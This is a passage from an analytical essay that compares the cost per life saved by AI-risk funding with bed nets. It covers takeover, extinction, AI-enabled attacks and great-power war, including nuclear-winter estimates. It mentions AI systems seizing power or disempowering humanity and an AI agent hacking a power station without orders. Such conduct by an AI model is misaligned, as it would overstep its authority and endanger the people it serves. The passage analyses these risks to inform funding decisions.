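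Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, are more sceptical about preventive war. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the conditions that would push a state towards one. Another version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, finds that the probability of a preventive attack is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. In a separate article, RAND researchers examined six ways AI could cause a major war and concluded that it probably won't.

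### Threatening a state's ability to retaliate

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, which Nikita Lalwani described in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez as the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one. States protect it by hiding some weapons in submarines and on mobile launchers. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI could help find these submarines and launchers, or make missile defences good enough to stop the missiles that survived a first strike.

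A state that feared losing its weapons this way might fire them early in a crisis. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) quotes a report's conclusion that a tracking system only has to look capable to be destabilising, and that a nearly effective one might be more dangerous than one that works. Patell and Guest doubt that AI could make retaliation harmless, since an attacker would have to prevent almost all of it.

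### Starting a war by mistake

In a King's College London study, language models used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that we can learn little about real wars from this result, because no political leader would let AI make such a decision. In late 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military found none for nuclear decisions.

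According to the same commentary, AI makes it more likely that people will start a nuclear war. Governments can count a rival's warheads but cannot easily measure its AI, which makes its AI easier to exaggerate. In the 1950s, Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in bombers and then in missiles, and both errors contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis. Faked images have already misled heads of state. New missiles that use AI to manoeuvre around defences could also cut the time leaders have to assess an attack from 15–30 minutes to less than ten.

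The United States and China have begun to address the risk of such mistakes. After a summit in September 2026, they agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks had begun and the two governments were setting up the channel, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* said each country would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on which incidents to share.

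A hotline like this could help if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power station without orders, since Washington could quickly explain what had happened. It would do less to prevent a deliberate attack on an AI programme, because a promise made over a hotline is no easier to enforce than any other promise.

### Deaths in a conventional war

A war on the scale of the Second World War would kill 300 million people today, but most wars kill far fewer. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller found that war deaths follow a heavy-tailed distribution and saw no sign that wars had become less likely to escalate. The researcher Stephen Clare has used Braumoeller's work to assess the risk of a third world war.

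If deaths in wars that kill at least a million people followed a heavy tail with the exponent of 0.5 that Ines chose for attacks, half of these wars would kill fewer than 4 million people, but the average would be about 91 million, and about one in twenty would kill 300 million or more. This is only a rough illustration, because history contains few wars between great powers and almost no use of nuclear weapons. Nuclear powers also have a strong reason to stop early. The border fighting between China and the Soviet Union in 1969 and between India and Pakistan in 1999 stayed small.

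### Deaths in a nuclear war

Most of the deaths in a large nuclear war might come from hunger. Luisa Rodriguez, whose work Lifland used, expected a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia to kill 30–75 million people directly. Shulman and Thornley cite her estimate that the famine afterwards would kill 5.5 billion. The direct toll she expected is lower than that of a conventional war on the scale of the Second World War, so nearly all the extra deaths from using nuclear weapons depend on the famine.

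The famine would begin with smoke from burning cities. If the fires were intense enough to lift the smoke above the clouds, rain could not wash it out, and it might block sunlight for five to ten years. Temperatures and rainfall would drop, and growing seasons would become too short for some crops. If the US and Russia used their entire arsenals, the fires could put 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere and cool the Earth's surface by more than 8 degrees on average, according to Scimex's *US-Russia nuclear war would plunge the world into 10 years of darkness*.

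Rodriguez expected only about 30 million tonnes of smoke, because she thought the United States and Russia would aim mainly at each other's nuclear forces. Missile silos usually stand among fields and grassland, which hold far less fuel than a city. In her model, strikes on military targets would produce about 9 million tonnes, strikes on American cities about 20 million, and strikes on Russian cities about 49 million.

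Her result was sensitive to modelling choices. She first estimated 20 million tonnes, then corrected some errors and allowed for several bombs hitting the same large city. These changes raised the chance of more than 50 million tonnes, her threshold for a severe nuclear winter, from just under 1% to about 11%.

The climate research is also disputed. Shulman and Thornley name Jon Reisner and Russell Seitz among those who doubt that the effects would be so severe. Critics question how much of a city would burn, how much smoke would rise high enough to last, and how climate models represent clouds. Collapsed concrete buildings, for instance, might smother fires. If most of the smoke stayed low, rain would soon remove it, and the death toll would be much closer to the number killed by the explosions. Rodriguez assumed that the climate research was right, and acknowledged that accounting for the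 chance that it is wrong could lower her estimate substantially.

A 2022 study led by Lili Xia, which Shulman and Thornley also cite, implies fewer deaths than Rodriguez's for the same amount of smoke. It found that about 5 billion people would have no food by the end of the second year, which seems to support her total, but it assumed 150 million tonnes of soot, five times as much as she expected. With only 30 million tonnes, Xia's method would give a much lower toll.

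They also depend on how well people could adapt. Farmers could plant hardier crops, and people could eat grain that now feeds animals. An article on nuclear winter at doc.surf summarises modelling in which livestock and fish could not replace lost crops in nearly all countries, and wasting less food helped only a little. Losing fertiliser, fuel and machinery could also cut harvests by as much as half. The number of deaths would depend heavily on whether countries kept trading food after the war, which a crop model cannot predict.

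Shulman's estimate is lower than Rodriguez's because he considers a severe nuclear winter less likely, expects the two countries to use fewer warheads, and thinks emergency food measures are more likely to work. He still expects billions of deaths.

All these estimates are for a war between the United States and Russia, but a war over AI would more probably involve China. AI Frontiers puts China's arsenal at about 600 warheads and the American arsenal at 3,700. China's smaller arsenal would reduce the smoke, though perhaps not by much. The first bombs aimed at cities would probably hit the largest ones, which have the most to burn, and the size of China's arsenal does not limit how many warheads the United States could fire.

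| Type of war | Deaths | Share of 8.2 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Limited conventional war | 1 million | 0.01% |
| Conventional war on the scale of the Second World War | 300 million | 4% |
| US–Russia nuclear war, direct deaths only | 30–75 million | 0.4–0.9% |
| US–Russia nuclear war, Shulman's estimate | Billions | Not stated |
| US–Russia nuclear war, Rodriguez's famine estimate | 5.5 billion | 67% |

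Ines uses an estimate of 2 billion deaths for a nuclear war. This is at the low end of Shulman's "billions" because China's arsenal is smaller and the sceptics may be right about smoke.

### How much of the war risk to attribute to AI

As with attacks, Ines should count only the deaths that AI adds. If AI changes only the chance of war, the expected number is:

(chance of war with AI competition − chance of war without it) × average toll

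Suppose Ines thinks major powers have a 12% chance of going to war by 2100 if they compete over AI, and a 10% chance if they don't. The difference is the 2 percentage points in her table.

Published forecasts of nuclear war don't give separate figures for the risk with and without AI. Shulman and Thornley put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next 100 years at around 3%, and Ord puts it at 5%. Forecasters on Metaculus give an 11% chance of a thermonuclear war before 2070. Rodriguez combined other people's estimates to get a 0.38% yearly chance of nuclear war between the United States and Russia, or about 25% by 2100 if it stays constant. These forecasters may already have allowed for AI, so treating their figures as the risk without AI could undercount the deaths AI causes.

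To get an average toll, Ines assumes that 80% of the wars AI adds would be limited conventional wars, 10% would match the Second World War, and 10% would go nuclear:

0.8 × 1 million + 0.1 × 300 million + 0.1 × 2 billion ≈ 231 million

Multiplying by 2% gives 4.6 million expected deaths. The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row. Rows that raise the probability of a larger war lower the probability of limited wars by the same amount.

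| Assumption | Expected deaths by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Ines's main estimate | 4.6 million |
| A nuclear war kills 50 million, with no famine | 0.7 million |
| A nuclear war kills 5.5 billion | 11.6 million |
| 30% of the wars go nuclear | 12.6 million |
| 30% of the wars match the Second World War | 5.8 million |
| AI adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of war | 1.2 million |
| AI adds 5 percentage points | 11.5 million |
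| AI adds 5 points, 30% go nuclear and each of those kills 5.5 billion | 84 million |

Changing only the disputed assumptions about nuclear winter can move the estimate from 0.7 million to 11.6 million deaths. Even so, Ines's main estimate of war deaths adds less than 2% to the 320 million deaths she expects from extinction and partial die-offs.

She can check her assumptions against the nuclear forecasts. In her main estimate, AI adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of nuclear war, which is small next to the 3% that Shulman and Thornley give for the next century. In the last row it adds 1.5 points, half of their figure. Someone who accepts RAND's view that preventive war is unlikely would need another reason to believe that AI adds so much.

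AI could also make a war deadlier without making it more likely. Suppose the chance of a great-power war is 10% with or without AI, but faster weapons raise the share of wars that go nuclear from 10% to 15%. That adds half a percentage point to the chance of nuclear war and about 10 million expected deaths, more than twice Ines's main estimate. Her row leaves these deaths out because it includes only wars that AI competition causes. To include them, she has to compare expected deaths with AI to expected deaths without it:

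added deaths = chance of war with AI × toll with AI − chance of war without AI × toll without AI

The result can be negative, because AI may also help prevent wars. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could check whether a data centre was obeying an agreement without revealing its secrets. Delaney hopes that better lie detection would help leaders trust one another's promises.

A donor needs to make the same comparison when a programme lowers one risk but raises another. If threats of sabotage slowed the race to superintelligence and cut Ines's takeover and extinction risk by a relative 1%, they would prevent 3.2 million expected deaths. But if those threats also raised the chance of war by 1.4 percentage points, the additional expected war deaths would cancel that benefit. Other proposals are meant to avoid this trade-off. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout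 Strategy*, would deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient, and *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint over threats of preventive war.

### Where the deaths would fall

Nuclear war would kill a much larger share of people in some countries than in others. The resulting cooling would hurt farming most in the far north. A fall of 2–3 degrees could end most agriculture in Canada, while crops in the southern United States would probably survive until the drop reached 4–6 degrees. Australia and New Zealand might do better because the surrounding ocean would keep them warmer. People in poor countries that import food could starve even if local harvests didn't fall, because food prices would rise beyond what they could pay.

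The article at doc.surf describes a war between the United States and Russia that kills more than 80% of humanity, including about 99% of people in the United States, Russia, Europe and China. More than 90% of the deaths occur in countries that took no part in the nuclear exchange, because the United States and Russia together have only about 6% of the world's people.

Where the deaths occur matters to a government that counts only its own citizens, but not to a donor who counts everyone equally. Shulman and Thornley assume that everyone in the world is equally likely to die in a global catastrophe, so one that kills 5 billion out of 9 billion people would kill 56% of Americans, or about 190 million. If a war with the same global toll had a 99% death rate in the United States, nearly 340 million Americans would die, and preventing it would be worth 1.8 times as much to the United States government.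 A conventional war fought mainly around Taiwan could instead kill a far smaller share of Americans than of people in East Asia.

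## Recomputing the cost per life saved across all outcomes

Lifland's calculation had one probability, one risk reduction and one share killed, because he treated AI risk as a single event. Ines has five outcome classes with very different tolls, and few programmes would affect them all equally. Research that stops AI systems from seizing power may do nothing to stop two governments from going to war over AI. Each class therefore needs its own risk reduction:

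lives saved = population × S × Σ (pᵢ × rᵢ × fᵢ)

The Σ means we calculate the product in brackets for each class and add the results. For class i, pᵢ is the probability, rᵢ is the relative risk reduction and fᵢ is the share killed. If catastrophes in some classes are likely to happen much later than those in others, each class needs its own cohort share, so S moves inside the brackets.

Some programmes reduce the number of deaths a catastrophe would cause without changing its probability. Food stocks, for example, would not prevent a nuclear war, but fewer people would starve after one. For such a programme, rᵢ is the fraction of the class's expected deaths that it prevents. The value of rᵢ can also be negative, as when threats of sabotage slow the race to superintelligence but make war more likely.

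A donor can't add up the reductions from separate programmes, because each leaves less risk for the next to remove. Shulman and Thornley illustrate this with an engineered pathogen that has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people this decade, and a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens would halve the second. Either programme alone would remove half a percentage point, but if both were funded, the second would remove only a quarter of a point.

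### From $375 to about $790

The table reworks Lifland's estimate one step at a time. Spending stays at $3 billion, the main risk stays at 10%, and the programme removes 1% of that risk. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Step | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive today dies in the catastrophe | 8 million | $375 |
| Half of humanity dies | 4 million | $750 |
| Only 90% of today's people are still alive when it happens | 3.6 million | $833 |
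| The programme also prevents 1% of attacks and wars | 3.8 million | $790 |

The half is Greenblatt's average toll for a takeover, from his notes for Redwood Research. A cohort share of 0.9 fits a catastrophe in about 2038. The last step adds a 5% chance of an attack with a mean toll of 29 million and a 1% chance of a nuclear war that kills 2 billion:

0.9 × 1% × (5% × 29 million + 1% × 2 billion) ≈ 193,000 lives

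Assuming extinction gives a figure of 8 million lives. The corrected figure is 3.6 million before attacks and wars are included, so assuming extinction inflates the figure by a factor of 2.2. Including attacks and wars lowers this factor to 2.1.

The share killed doubles the cost, the cohort share adds 11%, and the last step lowers it by 5%. Nearly all of that 5% comes from the assumed 1% chance that AI causes a nuclear war, which is high. In Ines's main estimate, AI adds only 0.2 percentage points to the chance of such a war. With her totals of 4.6 million expected deaths from war and 1.4 million from attacks, the last step would lower the cost only to about $820.

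Ines also expects the main risk to kill a smaller share of people, averaging 40%. With all her figures, the programme saves 2.9 million lives at about $1,020 each, and the inflation factor is 2.7.

### What a programme must achieve in each class

To match bed nets at $4,500 per life, a $3 billion programme has to save about 670,000 people. The table shows how large a cut that would take if the programme affected only one class, using Ines's expected deaths and a cohort share of 0.9.

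| Outcome class | Expected deaths | Lives saved by a 1% cut | Cut needed to match bed nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 200 million | 1.8 million | 0.4% |
| Takeover with partial die-off | 120 million | 1.1 million | 0.6% |
| Disempowerment without killing | Less than 3.6 million | Less than 32,000 | More than 20% |
| Great-power war | 4.6 million | 41,000 | 16% |
| Mass-casualty attack | 1.4 million | 13,000 | 53% |

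Using one r for every class can overstate what a specialised programme does. Suppose $3 billion of diplomacy cuts the risk of war by 1% and does nothing else. It saves 41,000 people, at more than $70,000 each. A donor who applied the 1% to all five classes would credit it with saving 2.9 million, about seventy times the correct number. The same mistake barely matters for a programme against takeover and extinction, because those classes contain nearly all the deaths.

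The low rows depend heavily on disputed death tolls. If the expected toll from AI-enabled attacks were 20 million, Ines's higher alternative figure, a 4% cut in attacks would be enough to match the nets' cost per life saved.

### How low the toll would have to be

With Lifland's other inputs, AI work and bed nets have the same cost per life saved when the share killed times the cohort share is about 8%. If the cohort share is 0.9, the break-even share killed is about 9%. A donor who accepts Lifland's risk and spending figures would therefore prefer bed nets only if they believed the average catastrophe kills less than about 9% of people. Someone who expects almost every AI takeover to kill no one could believe that, but 9% is well below Greenblatt's half or Ines's 40%.

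The death toll is therefore unlikely to decide the comparison alone, but tractability, meaning how much risk a given sum removes, could easily decide it. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, tried to value a career in the field and found that nobody had measured tractability. He assumed that each doubling of research effort removes a fixed fraction of the risk, and took 5% as his default from a range suggested in a forum comment. Depending on that assumption, he wrote, the work of about 1,100 people might lower the risk by 0.03 percentage points or by 3. Hazem later admitted errors in his risk figures, but those errors don't change the uncertainty about tractability.

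*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a study commissioned by the charity evaluator SoGive, bases its estimate on the AI safety community as a whole. It assumes that 300 to 10,000 people, each costing $70,000 to $150,000 a year, have worked for an average of three to seven years and reduced existential risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points. This gives a cost of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point). SoGive's reviewers suspected that the community might be smaller and its effect larger, which would lower the cost per basis point.

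If a catastrophe kills half of humanity and the cohort share is 0.9, removing one basis point of risk saves 360,000 present lives. The break-even price is then $1.62 billion per basis point, while Lifland's inputs imply $300 million.

| Input | Range | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| Share killed | 90% to 25% | $460 to $1,670 |
| Cohort share | 94% to 48% | $800 to $1,560 |
| Probability of catastrophe | 25% to 5% | $330 to $1,670 |
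| Cost of removing one basis point | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion | $5 to $3,470 |

Each row changes one input and keeps the others at the values that produced the $833 figure. The first three ranges span factors of two to five, and the last a factor of nearly 700. The top of the last range is still cheaper than bed nets, but the worst case, which combines the least favourable end of every assumption, costs $10.5 billion per basis point, or about $29,000 per life.

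These figures are also easy to get wrong. The same study cites an illustration from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, in which $8–20 billion buys a 0.6% reduction in existential risk. The study converts this to $1.6–4 million per basis point, but dividing the cost by 60 basis points gives $133–333 million, about eighty times as much.

### Doubts about what the money buys

In a Twitter discussion of Lifland's estimates, Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wrote that AI risk was substantially less tractable than the 80,000 Hours figure implied, given the projects then available to fund. He thought one might have to value future people for this work to be more cost-effective than bed nets. His colleague Alexander Berger and the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had similar doubts. Lifland leaned towards pessimism too. He had seen much higher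 estimates from people working on AI risk, but he discounted them because believing in their own work helps motivate them.

Muehlhauser's point is about the next dollar, but an estimate for the whole community gives an average. One reader who raised diminishing returns guessed that later donations achieve 10 to 100 times less than the first billion dollars did. If $833 were the cost per life saved for that first billion, a tenfold fall in effectiveness would raise it to $8,330, and bed nets would save lives at a lower cost. No plausible correction to the death toll would change the cost that much.

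The money might even increase the risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting on Hazem's post, argued that the hard part of working on AI is having a positive effect at all, since useless work still distracts people and exaggerated results encourage false hope. Michael Dickens believed that much past safety research had done harm by making AI easier to sell, which sped up its development. He advised people not to start a career in the field until they could explain how earlier work had gone wrong and how they would avoid the same mistakes.

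Another commenter on the post cited Rethink Priorities' default assumptions for a small AI safety project, which give it a 96.4% chance of making no difference and, if it does make one, a 70% chance that the effect is good. If the harm would be as large as the benefit, and the $833 counted only the benefit, the 30% chance of harm cancels three-sevenths of the expected gain and raises the cost per life saved to about $1,460. If harm and benefit were equally likely, the project would save nobody in expectation, whatever share of people the catastrophe killed.

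Estimates of tractability also go out of date quickly. In a comment on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Claire Zabel pointed out that AI changes faster than global health, so cost-effectiveness estimates stay useful for less time. The bed-net figure has changed little since 2021, while a 2021 figure for AI safety would describe a field with different models and different projects to fund.

A government can tolerate much more of this uncertainty than a donor choosing between charities. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, starts from a willingness to pay $100,000 per person to avoid a 1% risk of death, or $10 million per life. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified without valuing future generations, though this also depends on how well the spending works. The programme could be thousands of times less effective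 than Lifland assumed and still save lives for less than $10 million each.

### Saving lives without lowering existential risk

Moving one percentage point of probability from extinction to bloodless disempowerment prevents 80 million expected deaths among 8 billion people. Existential risk stays the same, since humanity loses its future in either case. A cohort share of 0.9 lowers the count to 72 million present lives, worth up to $324 billion at the cost of saving a life with bed nets. A longtermist who thinks the two futures are equally bad would place almost no value on the change.

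A programme might turn extinction into bloodless disempowerment by giving AI systems a slight concern for people that persists even if the rest of their training fails. Per basis point, it would save twice as many lives as a programme that prevents catastrophes in general, because extinction kills everyone and the average catastrophe kills half of humanity.

Counting only deaths can also favour a programme that increases existential risk. Suppose a policy of surrendering quickly to AI systems cuts the chance of extinction by one percentage point and raises the chance of bloodless disempowerment by five. Existential risk rises by four points, but the policy still prevents 80 million expected deaths. A donor who found this unacceptable would have to give disempowerment a weight, w, of more than 0.2, because at 0.2 the 400 million additional people expected to lose control count as 80 million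 deaths and cancel the gain.

Refuges, which are bunkers or remote settlements whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild, have the opposite effect. Shulman and Thornley accept that refuges would save at most a small portion of the people alive today. If a $3 billion refuge for 10,000 people replaced one percentage point of extinction risk with an equal risk of a catastrophe that left 10,000 survivors, it would save 100 lives in expectation, at $30 million each. Existential risk would fall by up to one percentage point, ten times as much as in Lifland's example.

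They also propose that governments fund refuges based on what citizens would pay for humanity's survival, which many people care about even if they won't benefit. If each American would give $5 a year, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges. This payment reflects a moral commitment to the future, so a donor shouldn't count it as present lives saved.

An island refuge is a partial exception because, as a commenter on their argument observed, protecting it also protects everyone who already lives there. If the island had 5 million people, the same one-point shift would save 50,000 lives at $60,000 each, which is still far more than it costs to save a life with bed nets.

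Nuclear war shows the same split between saving present lives and reducing existential risk. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over a century at 5%, and the chance of one that destroys humanity's potential at 0.1%. If a full-scale war kills 5 billion people, cutting each chance by 1% of its value would save about 2.3 million present lives and lower existential risk by 0.001 percentage points. The AI programme in the reworked example saves 3.6 million present lives and lowers existential risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is 1.6 times as many lives and 100 times the reduction in risk.

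### Errors that distort the total

A donor can easily discount twice for takeovers that kill nobody. Greenblatt's figure of one half is an average over all takeovers, including those. If Ines removed the 4.5 points she gives to disempowerment without killing and then applied his figure to the remaining 5.5 points, she would count the survivors of those takeovers twice. The programme would seem to save 2 million lives at about $1,520 each, instead of 3.6 million at $833. She should either apply the average to the whole 10% or use a separate death toll for each class of takeover.

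Using the median toll instead of the mean distorts the estimate most when a few terrible outcomes account for most of the expected deaths. For attacks, replacing Ines's mean of 29 million deaths with her median of 400,000 would leave out more than 98% of expected deaths. For takeovers that kill either everyone or nobody, raising the share that kill everyone from 45% to 55% moves the median toll from zero to all of humanity, while the mean rises only from 45% to 55% of humanity.

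People saved from one AI catastrophe may still die in another. This background risk can matter a lot when future generations count. One of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's biosecurity estimates values a million years of future lives and puts the cost per life-year at no more than $5. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) assumes a 20% chance of existential catastrophe each century, which raises that cost to at least $50 because most of those future lives would never happen anyway.

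The correction is much smaller for present lives, since nearly all of them will end within a century. Suppose engineered pandemics have a 3% chance of killing everyone before AI could, and nuclear war has a 5% chance. There would then be a 92% chance that anyone would be left for the AI programme to save, which raises the cost per life saved from $833 to about $900. A later catastrophe would shorten the lives the programme had saved, so it would reduce the number of life-years saved but not the number of lives.

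The same dangers threaten children saved by bed nets. Hazem gives the example of a child saved at two who dies in an AI catastrophe at about four, gaining two years instead of 58. A donor who applies background risk only to AI work overstates the benefit of bed nets.

Adding up separate risks carries a similar danger. Adding Ord's 10% for AI to the 3% and 5% gives 18%, but Shulman and Thornley use 17% because each of Ord's figures assumes that no other existential catastrophe has happened first.

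Thorstad also objects to estimating each factor separately and multiplying the averages, which he thinks is right only if their product never varies. It is enough for the factors to be independent, but in AI risk they probably aren't, because people who think a catastrophe is likely also tend to expect it to be deadlier. Suppose a donor thinks two forecasters are equally likely to be right. One gives a 19% risk with 80% of people killed, and the other gives a 1% risk with 20% killed. Multiplying the average risk (10%) by the average share killed (50%) gives an expected loss of 5% of humanity. Calculating the expected loss for each forecast and then averaging gives 7.7%, which lowers the cost per life saved from $833 to about $540.

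Tractability may have the opposite effect, because AI may be most dangerous when its problems are hardest to solve. If $3 billion removes 0.2% of the risk when the first forecaster is right and 1.8% when the second is, the average reduction is still 1%. But the money now reduces risk least in the scenario that accounts for most of the deaths, so saving a life costs about $2,450. A donor can avoid the error by multiplying the factors within each scenario before averaging.

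### Side benefits against smaller disasters

Everything so far assumes that the programme is mainly useful against the worst outcomes. A reader of *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* objected that most work against extinction also prevents smaller catastrophes, which are far more likely. For instance, efforts to stop a pathogen that could kill everyone would also help stop one that could kill 100 million. The reader wouldn't have been surprised if these side benefits raised the value of the work tenfold. A reader of Lifland's post expected most of the deaths to come from catastrophes that humanity survives, because smaller disasters usually outnumber larger ones by so much.

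This argument is strong for pandemics. Shulman and Thornley estimate that the pandemic programmes they recommend for the United States would pay for themselves even if they prevented only pandemics like COVID-19. That pandemic cost the country an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another by 0.2 percentage points is worth up to $32 billion a year, more than the programmes would cost. Pandemics that bad have struck about once a century, so to achieve that reduction the programmes would have to prevent one in five. One of Lifland's readers noted that investment in vaccine technology had already had this kind of benefit, since COVID vaccines saved an estimated 20 million lives.

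A tenfold gain is harder to get for AI. The programme in the reworked example saves 3.6 million lives. For it to save 36 million by cutting every risk by 1%, smaller AI disasters would have to cause 3.6 billion expected deaths, but Ines expects attacks and war to cause 6 million. Even if the programme prevented all of those attacks and wars, it would save only 5.4 million more people and lower the cost per life saved to about $330.

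Higher death tolls would strengthen the argument. The highest figures Ines considered were 20 million expected deaths from attacks and 84 million from war. If a programme also prevented a tenth of these deaths, it would save 13 million people in all, at about $230 each. This improves on $833 by a factor of 3.6, a larger change than the correction for the share killed. A donor who expects such tolls, and knows of work that would prevent a tenth of the deaths, should include them in the estimate.

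Some programmes also prevent disasters that don't involve AI. Checks on orders of synthetic genetic material can stop an attacker whether or not a chatbot helped. Ines's table leaves out attacks without AI, but an estimate for the programme should include the lives it saves from those attacks too. The experts' baseline chance of a large human-caused epidemic is 0.3% a year. With a mean toll of 29 million, such epidemics would kill an expected 87,000 people a year, or 6.4 million by 2100 if the chance stays constant. This is more than four times the 1.4 million deaths that Ines expects AI to add through attacks.

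## Checking published estimates for assumed extinction

Ines chose every input herself, so she knows which ones assume that people die. A reader of a published estimate usually sees only a cost per life or a share of GDP, and has to work back to the assumptions behind it. Four questions uncover most of them:

1. What does the risk figure cover? It may refer to extinction, existential catastrophe or takeover, from AI alone or from every cause, over a decade or a century.
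2. What share of people does the author assume would die?
3. Whom does the author count, and at what date?
4. Does the author report lives or life-years, and how many years does each death cost?

It is a mistake to assume that everyone dies when the risk figure also covers outcomes short of extinction, as Lifland did with Ord's 10%. The assumption is fine if the figure is for extinction alone.

### Lewis's cost per life-year

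In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Lewis estimated what preventing extinction is worth to someone who sees no value in creating new people. He assumed that the risk of extinction was 1% over the century, or 0.01% a year, and that spending $1 billion in a year would cut that year's risk by 1%. Extinction would take 32.5 years from each of 7.6 billion people, or 247 billion life-years. His simulation gave a mean cost of $9,200 per life-year, with a range of $1,500 to $26,000.

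Lewis's risk figure and his death toll match. His 1% is the risk of extinction from any cause, so the share killed is 1 by definition. The cohort share is also 1, because the money lowers the risk in the year the donor spends it.

Lewis underestimated the average number of years lost by subtracting a mean age of 38 from a life expectancy at birth of 70.5. His mean age also looks too high, since half the world's people were under 31.1 even in 2026. Replacing his 32.5 years with the average of 48 that UN projections imply lowers his $9,200 figure to about $6,200.

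The $9,200 is also an average of the costs per life-year in each simulation, which can be much higher than the spending divided by the expected number of life-years saved. Suppose $1 billion is equally likely to save 100,000 or 500,000 life-years. The cost per life-year is then either $10,000 or $2,000, which averages $6,000. But the expected number of life-years saved is 300,000, at about $3,300 each. Lewis's expected number was around 330,000 per $1 billion, or about $3,000 each. Allowing 48 years per person lowers this to roughly $2,000.

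Lewis also left out catastrophes that fall short of extinction. If a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity were ten times as likely as extinction, and the spending cut both risks by 1%, it would save twice as many people in expectation as cutting the extinction risk alone. All these corrections lower the estimated cost per life-year, though $2,000 is still far more than the figure of about $75 for bed nets.

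Lewis's inputs imply that $1 billion would save 7,600 lives, at about $132,000 each. That is 350 times Lifland's cost per life of $375, although both men assumed that everyone would die. Lewis's estimate of the risk is a tenth of Lifland's, and cutting the century's risk by 1% costs $100 billion on his assumptions, compared with $3 billion on Lifland's.

A commenter on the post described an earlier model that put the loss from extinction at 245 billion health-adjusted life-years, almost exactly Lewis's figure, but arrived at a cost of only £2 per year of healthy life. The model used a 7% chance of existential catastrophe by 2050 and assumed that £5 billion would lower that chance by one percentage point. In retrospect, the commenter thought the cost should have been at least 10 to 100 times higher. The model treated existential catastrophe as the death of everyone, and its 9.8 billion victims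 included people not yet born.

### An American's chance of dying in a catastrophe

Shulman and Thornley estimate that Americans have on average about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster over the next decade. That is about ten times their chance of dying in a car accident. Combining Ord's 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war gives 17% over a century. If the risk is the same every decade, it must be about 1.85% a decade:

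1 − (1 − 0.0185)¹⁰ ≈ 17%

They define a catastrophe as killing at least 5 billion people, out of a population of fewer than 9 billion, so each person's chance of dying in one is at least 5/9. Multiplying this by 1.85% gives 1.03%. They then allow for the 6.45% of Americans alive today who will die of other causes during the decade, which lowers the figure to about 1%. This adjustment serves the same purpose as the cohort share.

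However, Ord's figures for AI and pandemics are for existential risks, and an existential catastrophe need not kill 5 billion people. Of Ines's 10%, 4.5 percentage points are for disempowerment that kills almost nobody. If half of the partial die-offs in her estimate killed at least 5 billion people, only 4 points would meet Shulman and Thornley's definition. The combined risk would then be 11.5% a century, and an American's minimum chance of dying in such a catastrophe within the decade would be 0.68%, before allowing for deaths from other causes.

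The 1% is better as a central estimate than as a minimum. Catastrophes that meet the definition may kill far more than 5 billion people, and a pandemic that destroyed humanity's potential would probably kill nearly everyone. The table replaces the 5/9 with Ines's average of 40% for AI and 100% for pandemics. It keeps 5/9 for nuclear war, although that death toll depends on disputed famine estimates.

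| Cause | Chance per decade | Chance of dying if 5/9 of people are killed | Revised share killed | Revised chance of dying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1.05% | 0.58% | 40% | 0.42% |
| Engineered pandemic | 0.30% | 0.17% | 100% | 0.30% |
| Nuclear war | 0.51% | 0.28% | 5/9 | 0.28% |
| Total | 1.85% | 1.03% | | 1.00% |

The two errors almost cancel. Shulman and Thornley also acknowledge leaving out engineered pandemics that kill 5 billion people without ending humanity's prospects, and all smaller catastrophes. A 5% chance over the century of a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity would add about 0.05 percentage points per decade.

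The assumption that every decade is equally dangerous could matter more. Shulman and Thornley note that the main danger from AI and pandemics may be more than ten years away, though humanity may also be better prepared by then. The summit attendees surveyed in February 2026 gave a median date of 2033 for AGI, which suggests that much of the AI risk could come soon. If half of Ord's 10% fell within the next decade, each person would have about a 2% chance of dying from AI alone, even if a catastrophe killed only 40% of people.

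### When the toll affects the government's decision

Shulman and Thornley also use the 5/9 to value a package of precautions they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value each life at $7 million and discount the benefit by 7% a year, which gives $646 billion. They calculate that about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to people alive in 2025, so the benefit to present Americans is about $517 billion.

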